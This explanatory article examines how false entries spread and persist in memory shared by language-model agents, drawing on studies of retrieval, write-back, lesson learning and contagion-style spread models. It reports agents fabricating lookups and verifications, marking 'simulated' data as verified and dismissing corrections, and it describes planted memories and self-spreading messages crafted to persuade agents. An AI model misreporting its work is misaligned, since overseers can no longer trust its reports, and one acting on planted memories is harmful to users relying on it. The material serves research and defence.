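# How errors become entrenched in memory shared by language-model agents

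## What shared agent memory is and when an error in it becomes entrenched

Shared agent memory is written information that several AI agents can read and add to, and that outlasts any one agent's work. In most systems it is plain text, such as a folder of notes, a database of short facts, or a set of linked pages. Agents use it to pass on what they have found, but they can also pass on their mistakes. An agent that reads a wrong note may act on it and then write another note based on it. After a few rounds, the whole team treats the mistake as settled, although no agent ever established that it was true.

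### Agents, context and the shared store

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool may run a program, search a folder or send a message. The model reads the result, chooses the next step, and repeats this until the task ends.

At each step, the model can take into account only the text in its context (instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool output). Context has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and becomes less reliable before reaching it. The model's underlying design relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. Anthropic explains that this spreads the model's attention more thinly as the context grows, so recall gets worse. Because context is limited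 and is lost when the run ends, agents write notes outside it and load them again later.

A single agent keeps such notes for its own use. A team keeps a shared store, which is memory outside any one model's context that several agents can write to and read from. Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes running such a team at work. He uses a shared store because a person would otherwise have to retype the project's background, lessons and past decisions for every new agent, and nobody remembers them all. Large teams need one even more. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to help reproduce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

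### From observation to entry and back

Agents use a shared store in a cycle. One agent observes something and writes it down, and a later agent retrieves that entry, acts on it, and writes a new one.

Each item in the store is called an entry. GitHub (2026) gives an example from the memory that its Copilot agents share. A code-review agent finds that a version number has to match in three files. It saves that fact, the three line locations that support it, and a reason for remembering it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines the saving of an entry, called a write, as *w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*), where *a* is the writing agent, *c* the content, *s* the scope (who may see it), *t* the time and *p* the provenance. Provenance is the record of where an entry came from: its writer, its source, its time and any earlier entries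 it was based on.

Retrieval is the step that selects entries and places them in an agent's context. Copilot loads the most recent memories for a project when a session starts, while many other systems search for the entries closest in meaning to the task. Either way, the reading agent sees a few lines of text but not the work that produced them, and often not their provenance. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, reports that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

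The agent then acts, and later it writes to the memory again. Write-back happens when the new entry restates or builds on one that the agent has just read. This can be deliberate. Copilot's designers, for example, encourage an agent to store a memory again after checking it and finding it useful, so that the memory's date stays recent.

The AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue common goals, shows how much an agent's memory can lose in a single round. Kozobarich followed the experiment as an outside observer and describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent has to choose what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary. Doubts and reasons tend to get lost in the process. After enough summaries, Kozobarich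 writes, "only the conclusion survives", and the agent takes it as given in the next session.

### Notes, searchable records and graphs

The simplest store is a set of files. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, describes coding agents that read a file of project instructions written by people and also keep files of their own notes. The main advantage of such files is that people can open and edit them, but old decisions, debugging notes and guesses pile up in them. A wiki is a set of linked pages that a model keeps up to date. Searchable text records suit larger collections. The system leaves the original documents unchanged and finds relevant passages on request. A graph stores facts as relations between things ("this person manages that team"), often with dates, so that an agent can look up what was true last spring as well as what is true now.

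How an error develops depends less on the form of the memory store than on whether an entry is a raw record or an inference. Ding and colleagues separate episodic traces, which log what happened (messages, tool calls, outputs, times), from semantic facts, which an agent extracts from those logs. For example, a line recording that a server accepted a request at 14:03 is a trace, while "The server is reliable" is an inference that goes well beyond it. In an example from AAIF, a user picks Python for one prototype, and a memory system may record a lasting preference that the user never declared. The overview also warns against storing agents' inferences alongside conventions that a project's maintainers have approved. If nothing distinguishes the two, agents can come to treat a passing observation as a rule.

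### Tencent's Team Memory

Stores of this kind are now ordinary products. GitHub turned on its shared memory by default for individual paying subscribers in March 2026, according to its *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In August, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta version of Team Memory. This hub combines four kinds of content, according to Kerner's *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (2026). Chat Memory condenses conversations through four layers, from the raw exchange to a stable profile of the user. Skills are procedures drawn from completed work, LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages, and Code-Graph maps a program's parts and their connections. New items are private until their owners choose to share them. The open-source project behind Team Memory collected more than 20,000 GitHub stars in 90 days, according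 to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026). Stars are GitHub's form of bookmark, so they show interest in the project but don't measure its use.

Team Memory keeps an owner, a version, a status and a usage history for each item. Kerner could not find any process in the documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused, or for resolving a conflict between two agents' memories. Developers raised the same problems on the social network X within hours of the launch. Blake Murphy wrote that "a wrong fact written once now propagates to every teammate's agent" and asked how correction would work. Austin Green asked which memory takes precedence when two teammates' agents have written contradictory facts about the same piece of code. He expected shared memory to go wrong faster than a single agent's, because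 one outdated entry reaches people who never saw the session that produced it. GitHub's engineers wrote that their biggest concern about their own system was the effect of outdated, incorrect or maliciously injected memories.

### An invented example: the request limit

Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop and needs to know how many requests a minute an outside payment service accepts. The true limit is 60, counted separately for each clock minute. The agent starts its test 30 seconds into a clock minute and sends 100 requests over the next 60 seconds. The service accepts them all because only 50 fall in each clock minute. The agent notes that the service "probably" allows 100 requests a minute, but the entry that reaches the shared store is "Payment service limit: 100 requests per minute," which omits both the "probably" and any mention of the test.

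Three agents rely on this entry. A billing agent sets the nightly invoicing job to 90 requests a minute, below the supposed limit, and the service refuses 30 of every 90. A debugging agent looks into the failed payments, retrieves the entry, rules out the limit because 90 is less than 100, and blames the network. A documentation agent writes a setup guide with the line "Keep payment traffic under the provider's ceiling of 100 calls a minute." That line is a write-back that rewords the first entry without linking to it, so anyone who searches the store now finds two entries that agree.

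*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents what an agent knows about an attribute as a probability *b*(*h*) for each possible answer *h*. Most memory systems store only the most likely answer and discard the rest, which is how the "probably" is lost. If the test leaves the agent with a probability of 0.55 for a limit of 100, 0.25 for 60 and 0.2 for anything else, the system stores "100". It would also store "100" if the agent were 99% sure, so no reader can tell the two cases apart.

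Liao and colleagues call the result self-reinforcing error. In their example, an agent meets a few timeouts, perhaps from a temporary overload, and stores the conclusion "API X failed" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Later agents avoid the API, so they never make the call that would show it working. The request limit is different because an estimate that is too high produces refusals, which are evidence against it. The debugging agent had that evidence and explained it away. If the entry had given a limit that was too low, such as 30, every job would have run without refusals but more slowly than necessary, and nothing would have prompted anyone to check the limit.

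### What counts as entrenchment

A wrong entry becomes entrenched when it persists, gains readers who rely on it, and becomes harder to correct. A false note that sits unread for a year has persisted but is not entrenched, because it does no damage and can be removed by deleting one line. The request limit is more entrenched. Correcting it now means changing two entries, a job setting and a mistaken diagnosis, and the store lacks the one record that would expose the mistake, the timing of the test. Entrenchment therefore grows with each agent that builds on the entry.

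A single wrong answer is a smaller problem than an error saved in shared memory. If the testing agent had only told a user "100 a minute" in a chat and saved nothing, later agents would not have inherited the error.

A stale entry was correct once and no longer is. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) calls a memory stale when the current record on the question withdraws what the memory states. The request-limit entry was never correct, so its date would not have helped anyone spot the problem. Stale entries can also become entrenched, and one reason is that agents rarely check an entry that reads as settled. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents running on six models inherited six one-line memories and could look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory warned that a certain discount had lost customers and ruled out using it again. The agents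 looked up its source in about a fifth of episodes (181 of 900), compared with two-thirds when the same memory carried no warning. Where a newer record had lifted the ban, 116 of 150 decisions still followed the old memory. In the 32 episodes where an agent had chosen to look, it followed the newer record every time. The scenario is artificial and doesn't show how often such bans go stale in practice.

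A planted entry is written to mislead. It can persist and spread by the same routes as an honest mistake, but its author can choose the wording that readers are least likely to question. Honest mistakes are sometimes worded this way by accident. Ward was watching an agent's reasoning when it attributed to him a decision he had never made, which was the opposite of what he wanted. An earlier agent had written it into a document, and Ward notes that entries in the store remain after the run that wrote them ends. He saw no malice in it, since models habitually narrate joint work as "we decided" or "you approved". But an agent that takes a line for a human decision tends to stop questioning it.

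An error became entrenched in the AI Village in 2025, when its agents were trying to gather 100 people for a story reading. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents kept referring to a list of 93 contacts that had never existed, and spent hours searching for the file. One agent reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. Ten days later, while correcting a similar memory of lost replies to a sign-up form, the organiser said that one agent had probably made it up and then all of them had recorded it. A language model wrote most of AI Digest's account, but the account reproduces the organiser's message directly. Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, and adds that when people told the agents the document did not exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting and pointed to their logs, which proved only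 that they had searched. The agents kept separate memory files and talked in a common chat, so the error was stored in several places and clearing one file would not have removed it.

### Where the request-limit error could have stopped

The agent could first have caught the error during the test. If it had run the test again, starting on the minute, the first refusal would have come at request 61. The provider's documentation would also have given the correct figure. When the agent wrote the entry, it could have kept the word "probably" and added a line about how it had arrived at the number. The store then accepted the entry without comparing it with anything. A write gate, which is a check that decides whether a proposed entry may enter the store, might have held it back.

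After that, the agents that read the entry could have caught the error. The billing agent could have tested the limit before relying on it. The debugging agent had the best chance, because it saw a stream of refusals that a limit of 60 would have explained exactly, but it used the entry to dismiss them. The documentation agent could have named the first entry as its source. Because it did not, a later reader may count the guide as a second, independent finding. Consolidation, the periodic rewriting of a store by summarizing, merging or deleting entries, could expose the error, or it could merge both versions into one entry worded even more confidently.

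The last chance to correct the error comes when somebody finds out that the limit is 60. If that person corrects only the original entry, the guide still gives 100 and the invoicing job still sends 90 requests a minute. Researchers have studied these late stages much less than the early ones. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, many of them under several headings. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, 87 with validation, which checks information between writing and use, and 27 with rollback, which undoes the effects of a bad record.

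## How a wrong entry is written, retrieved and carried into answers

The request-limit error began as a wrong inference from an accurate observation. Other wrong entries begin with a fact an agent made up or a result it misread. Any of these errors can be stopped at four points: when an agent writes the entry, while the entry is in the store, when another agent retrieves it, and when that agent uses it.

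### Where wrong entries come from

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and recorded the earliest mistake in each run whose consequences reached the final failure. Most of the runs were attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. A separate copy of Anthropic's model Claude read each log from start to finish and filled in a form, following a written protocol.

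| Kind of origin | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | An agent chose wrongly although it had adequate information | 40 |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted a fact, result or check that it had never obtained | 25 |
| Integration | An agent misread or dropped an observation in its input | 10 |
| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 |
| Interface | A tool or its connection failed | 7 |
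| Specification | The task description was defective from the start | 4 |
| Environment | An outside system was at fault | 1 |

A wrong decision becomes a wrong entry when an agent writes it into a plan. In 71 of the 95 runs, the mistake first corrupted the team's working knowledge, such as its plan, its fact sheet or its belief about what a web page showed. The fabrications look more like ordinary false entries than the wrong decisions do. Some agents claimed to have looked something up or verified it when they had not. Others passed a dummy value such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which reported success anyway.

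The table has no separate row for inferences recorded as observations, which can fall under several of the existing rows. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes how such entries arise when an agent combines individually supported facts into a stronger statement, for instance by adding a cause, changing the time of an event or recording a plan as already carried out. An agent that knows there was a release on Friday and that the website was slow that day might write that the release slowed the website. The entry could be false even though both facts would pass a check.

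Cloos, Norelli and colleagues saw this in agents that nobody had tried to mislead (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026). They left 13 agents, each alone, on a simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour the agent's context was lost and only its files remained. One agent found that a ring flew farther than other objects and concluded that its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation contains no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared throws that were not comparable. Another agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried again from a higher spot, and the rock stayed in place.

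In many products, a separate program extracts memories from conversations, and it makes errors of its own. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scored the memories that five such products extracted from long simulated conversations. None scored above 62% for accuracy, and on a longer version of the test, padded with irrelevant talk, the scores fell to between 26% and 46%. The test conversations also contained false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. If the assistant refers to "your friends Linda and Mark" and the user answers about Linda and Joseph, the system should not store Mark. On the longer test, MemOS ignored only 29% of these details. Memobase ignored 85%, but it also missed most of the true facts. Newer systems may do better, but the trade-off is likely to remain, since a system that stores more of a conversation will also store more of what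 is wrong in it.

The simplest protection at this stage is to refuse any claim without a source. Wang and colleagues judged that recording provenance would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of their runs, most of which involved fabrication. A store can also accept a doubtful claim without treating it as true. The design in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) separates confirmed facts, claims awaiting verification, and replaced or rejected claims. *WorldLines* (2026) describes a robot memory that marks a reported fact, such as someone's remark that the laptop is on the sofa, as less reliable than something the robot saw. Such designs depend on correct labels, so an agent that mistakes its own inference for an observation will file it in the wrong place.

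### How entries survive

Once an agent has written a false note, it seldom removes it. The island agents' files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything. One agent had wrongly noted that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When Cloos and colleagues asked every agent to build the tallest tower it could, this one was among the weakest. They then erased every mention of the belief from a copy of the agent's files and compared the copy with the original over five one-hour runs. The copy built significantly taller towers. Because the two differed only in their notes, the experiment shows that the false belief recorded there caused the original's weaker performance. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents might do better by sharing their notes, since each had recorded different false beliefs and some had recorded none.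 That would help only if agents compared the notes, because an agent that used the first one it found could pick up an error it would never have made alone.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an assistant's memory to measure how long they last. The assistant discusses text and images with a user, and its memory is not shared with other agents. They chose questions that the assistant answered correctly and changed the records behind each answer to give a plausible wrong value. Then they replayed the rest of the conversation, during which the system kept merging new records into old ones. Because any change to a memory can slightly alter later outputs, they also ran controls that only reordered the sentences in the same records. Of 133 wrong values, 80% were still in memory at the end. Merging can restore a correct fact when the user mentions it again, but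 in most cases it did not.

Memory systems often fail to store new information. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the best of six products made the right change to about two-thirds of the memories that needed one, and the other five managed fewer than half. Fewer outdated entries remain than these failure rates suggest, because in many cases the system had never stored the old fact.

An error at this stage is easiest to remove if the original material still exists. Jiang and colleagues propose rewriting a faulty record from the conversation it came from, which works only if the system has kept that conversation. The other remedy is to test the claim again, as the island agent did with its rock.

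### How entries reach a reader

A false entry is as easy to retrieve as a true one. In the MemDoctor experiment, the altered record was always among the eight records retrieved for the question. Changing one value leaves the rest of the record intact, so it still matches the question. When Jiang and colleagues removed the needed fact instead of changing it, retrieval returned the record in 85% of cases.

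Where an agent stores something also affects whether anyone reads it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote messages designed to persuade agents to pass them on, and sent them down a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent lost its context between sessions, so a message could continue only if the agent had saved it to a file. Agents that saved it to the file the system loads at the start of every session successfully passed it on in 55% of their next meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. Keeping unchecked notes out of the files that every agent loads automatically should therefore reduce the damage they do, although correct notes kept out of those files will also get fewer readers.

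A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely resistant to them. A similar warning probably wouldn't work against honest errors. A warned agent can recognise the messages in these experiments because they contain requests to copy them, but a wrong number in a project note looks like any other number.

Retrieval can also miss the record that would correct a false one. Jiang and colleagues examined 394 wrong answers from a smaller model whose memory they had not altered. They traced 34% of the errors to retrieval, 18% to writing and 10% to updating. In the remaining 38%, the model had adequate records but still answered wrongly.

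### How entries change answers

After Jiang and colleagues planted a wrong value, the assistant answered 45% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 2% in the control runs. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the altered record as its evidence. Anyone who checked such an answer against the memory would have found that they matched.

The planted value raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the assistant could consult no other record or image with the correct fact, and by 10 points when it could. Independent support thus reduced the harm, but a shared store may also contain write-backs of the error. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time and did not test that case. They expect it to be the hardest to diagnose, since a model that checks its answer against memory will find the same wrong value everywhere. Even with a single planted value, a model that was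 not told its answer was wrong found no error in two-thirds of cases. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports that in shared stores, too, false claims that are admitted reach the reading agent's answer.

An agent can follow a wrong memory entry even when it knows the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had wrongly tied the word "Tuesday" to doubling a number. Given an arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised on its own that the correct answer was 61, but still applied the doubling and answered 122. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

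Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop errors at this last step. In their method, the model works backward from its answer. It checks whether the retrieved records support each fact it needs, then whether a lower-ranked record or an earlier version does, and finally whether the fact was ever written down correctly. On one test, this raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. The method corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, because the model had to check every answer without knowing which were wrong.

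### Contradicting evidence that agents ignored

In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had evidence against the error and did not use it, like the debugging agent in the request-limit example. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one of the 19, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

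The errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the wrong information a median of five times before the failure. The median gap between origin and failure was 5.5 steps, but a few errors took much longer to surface, so the mean was 17.9 steps and the longest gap was 126. Misread observations took longer to surface than fabrications (a median of 8.5 steps against 5), though there were only ten misread observations.

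Two agent systems account for 88 of the runs. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web browser agent, a coder and other specialists. Its errors took a median of 18 steps to surface, 90% of its runs contained contradicting evidence, and only 7% began with a fabrication. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles. Its errors took a median of 5 steps to surface, 64% of its runs contained contradicting evidence, and 39% began with a fabrication. Another 20% went wrong at the outset because the manager gave the group a garbled or substituted task. Longer runs leave more time for contradicting evidence to appear after an error, which may explain part of the difference.

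An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to problems in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form.

Every run in the sample failed, so these figures cannot show how often successful teams catch their errors. No person annotated a subset of the runs to check Claude's judgments, although the step it chose as the error's origin was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is not always where the error began. An ignored error was not the only problem in the 55% of Magentic-One runs that ended when a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding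 software printed an answer that no agent had given.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence would have caught 74% of them, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting would have caught 43%. Returning the agent to a saved earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, which the agent would have followed again. The researchers based these judgments on the logs and did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

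### A model of how an error spreads

When a reader repeats the error in its own writing, the cycle starts again with more sources. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) warns that honest agents may republish a false claim and so keep it alive after the agents that invented it have withdrawn. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this kind of spread with an equation borrowed from models of contagion:

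*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on the false claim in round *t*. The average over all agents, *S*(*t*), is the share of the team that the error has reached. The matrix *A* has entries *a*ᵢⱼ, which are 1 if agent *i* reads what agent *j* writes and 0 otherwise. The probability that one exposure makes a reader adopt the claim is β, and agents drop it at rate δ through forgetting, self-correction or outside checks.

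The first term on the right is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and keeps doing so. The second is the chance that it did not rely on the claim but now picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads. The product ∏ⱼ is the chance that none of those agents passes it on. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one other agent relying on the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round. If it reads four such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The model treats each exposure as independent, even if all four agents are repeating the same note.

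While few agents hold the claim, the equation is roughly linear, and the claim spreads if βρ(*A*) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it measures how strongly the connections feed back. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The model followed the observed curves closely, but this is weak support because they chose two parameters to match four points on each curve. They also tracked the spread of a random codeword instead of a false claim. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to correct it. The fitted values of δ, all between 0 and 0.025, are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a team would drop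 a factual error. The growth condition predicts no growth in the chain, which has a spectral radius of 0, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents there because a message can travel down a chain without any feedback. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic, not a guarantee about real systems.

A separate test of false claims used six common frameworks for building agent teams. The first agent was given an outdated notice about a data source in its standing instructions. Every agent came to rely on the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached the whole team, while the same error planted in a worker reached 10% of the agents in one and 16% in the other.

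Results were very different when the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. The claim reached the final product in at most 12% of tasks when it was stated plainly, except in one combination of framework and task type, where the rate was 47%. When it was presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it usually reached the final product in more than 85% of tasks, though one framework was more resistant than the rest. An honest mistake in a passing message is more like the plain claim, while one in a project's instruction file has the authority of the standing instructions in the first test.

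The model describes messages, but it can also describe a shared store if *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 means that agent *i* retrieves what agent *j* has written. It probably understates how long errors last in a store, because agents in the model stop spreading a claim once they drop it. In a store, other agents can still retrieve an old entry after the agent that wrote it has changed its mind.

A lower β or a higher δ would slow the spread. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns any that contradict the confirmed ones to the sender. In its strictest setting, the filter kept planted claims out of the final product in 94% of tasks. When the researchers left the checking on but turned off the blocking, planted claims stayed out in 3% of tasks, about the same as with no filter.

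## How faulty lessons and plans reproduce as memory grows

Agents save procedures as well as facts in a shared store: lessons from past runs, plans for recurring tasks, and skills (reusable instructions or scripts). A wrong procedure changes what later agents do, and the records of those runs become the evidence for new lessons.

Suppose the debugging agent in the request-limit example blames the network and saves a lesson: "Payment calls sometimes fail because of network faults. Retry until they succeed." The next agent retries its refused calls, and they go through once a new clock minute begins. An agent that later looks for lessons in the log of that run will see failures, retries and then success, and will probably conclude that retrying fixes network faults. The same mistake is then saved again, drawn from the log rather than copied from the first lesson, and a successful run now appears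 to support it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction.

Teams share lessons because it saves a lot of trial and error. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes ten agents that shared their successful runs and the rules they drew from those runs. They reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. But sharing also spreads one agent's bad rule to the other nine.

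### How a wrong lesson forms

*Hippo* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, describes a task that asked which code repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. The reference answer was "N/A". The program that wrote lessons had access to that answer, and it wrote that agents should return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, without giving a method for finding the repositories. Agents retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although matching repositories existed, so all 24 attempts failed. In a later version, the program had no access to the answer and no longer drew lessons from lucky successes. It wrote a procedure for sorting the user's projects by stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Because the designers made both changes together, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

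Lessons also lose their conditions, much as the request limit lost its "probably". *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports a manual check of lessons drawn from failed runs. With the model Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an observation or inference lost its conditions or gained unwarranted certainty 33% of the time. Stronger models generally made fewer errors.

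Agents sometimes endorse their own mistakes in the lessons they save. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again. In a sample of shop-service tasks that included failures, 22% of the lessons that agents wrote about a single run of their own endorsed an error this way.

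Zhu and colleagues then selected new tasks on which the agent retrieved such a lesson, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. The agent made the error in 50% of runs with the lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. Removing the lesson reduced errors less than correcting it because the agent often made the same mistake even without the lesson.

A lesson can be wrong even when the record behind it is accurate, if the outcome was due to luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this on 11 current models with 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, and a log of hundreds of past runs showed that one was clearly more reliable. A model wrote a lesson from a run in which an agent had picked the better tool and it had failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the last result before choosing a tool.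 It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after that failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39% of cases. The effect was also much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

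The rate also depended on the instruction given to the lesson writer. For failed runs, the writer originally had to explain why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implied that the agent had done something wrong. A neutral instruction, which also let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. No tool in the experiment had broken, so it is unclear whether agents given the neutral instruction would be slower to notice a broken tool.

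### How closely agents follow past experience

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this tendency experience-following. They studied an agent that writes code to query hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The driving agent showed the same trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but all three models are now old.

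Each record in these stores pairs a task with what the agent did. All the stores began with the same 100 or 180 records, and the researchers varied what the agents could add and what the system deleted. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Storage policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
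| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only results that pass a strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict check, delete rarely used records | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict check, delete records with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Strict check, both deletion rules | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

The hospital agent did worse when it added every record to memory than when it added none, although its store grew to 2,411 records. The strict check gave the best results, but it compared each result with the known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues used it in place of a human reviewer, and few real systems could have a person review every record.

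In a control experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of stored errors by letting the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replacing the path in each with the correct one. Performance improved immediately under every policy that added records. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the normal and corrected versions widened during the run, as expected if stored errors were causing new ones. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

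The first deletion rule removes a record that agents have retrieved no more than α times in a recent period. For the hospital agent, α was 0 and the period was 200 tasks. This rule shrank the hospital store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. The second rule looks at how agents performed when they used a record. Once agents have retrieved it *f* times, with *f* at least 5, the system deletes it if

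(1/*f*) ∑ₘ Φ(*q*ₘ, *e*ₘ) ≤ β

Here Φ scores the agent's output *e*ₘ on task *q*ₘ, the *m*th task for which the agent retrieved the record, and β is the lowest acceptable average score. This rule can remove a record that is correct but causes agents to make mistakes on tasks that only look similar.

The second rule depends on a reliable score, because a weak judge admits bad records and then deletes some of the good ones. When the language model judged both what to add and what to delete, the rule cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%.

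Later work suggests that agents follow records of past runs much more closely than written lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that blanked, scrambled or replaced agents' memories across 13 models and nine test environments. Success usually fell sharply when the records were altered but barely changed when the lessons were. The same was true of a memory system shared by several agents, including when it ran on GPT-5.2.

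A wrong lesson may therefore have no effect. But Zhao and colleagues mostly used garbled or irrelevant text. In the experiments by Nakayashiki and by Zhu and colleagues, the lessons that misled agents made sense and bore directly on the next decision. Agents may well ignore a vague lesson but still follow a clear one that is wrong.

### Why deleting the first lesson may not be enough

Wang and colleagues describe the cycle with two stores. Before task *k*, the trajectory memory is

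*M*ₖ = {(τⱼ, *e*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) : *j* < *k*}

where τⱼ is an earlier task, *e*ⱼ the trajectory (the full record of what the agent did and observed) and *y*ⱼ the outcome. The abstraction memory *S*ₖ holds the rules, summaries and skills inferred from such records. To write a new abstraction, a model takes a set of records *H* from *M* and produces *s* = φ(*H*).

An old lesson can shape a trajectory, which can then become part of *H* and lead to a new lesson that repeats the old mistake. Deleting the old lesson changes *S* but not *M*, and it doesn't remove any later lessons already derived from those trajectories. In the payment example, someone who deletes the first retry lesson still has the second one and a log that could produce a third.

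A new lesson continues the cycle if it is bad, has a bad parent and enters the store. The probability of this is *q*αη, where *q* is the probability that the records in *H* include a run for which an agent had retrieved a bad lesson, α is the probability that the new lesson is then bad, and η is the probability that the store accepts it. If these values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability would be 18% for each new lesson. Leaving affected runs out of *H* would reduce *q* to zero, but the store would need lineage to identify them. Better lesson writing lowers α, and a write gate lowers η. The formula covers only one round and does not imply that errors multiply over many rounds.

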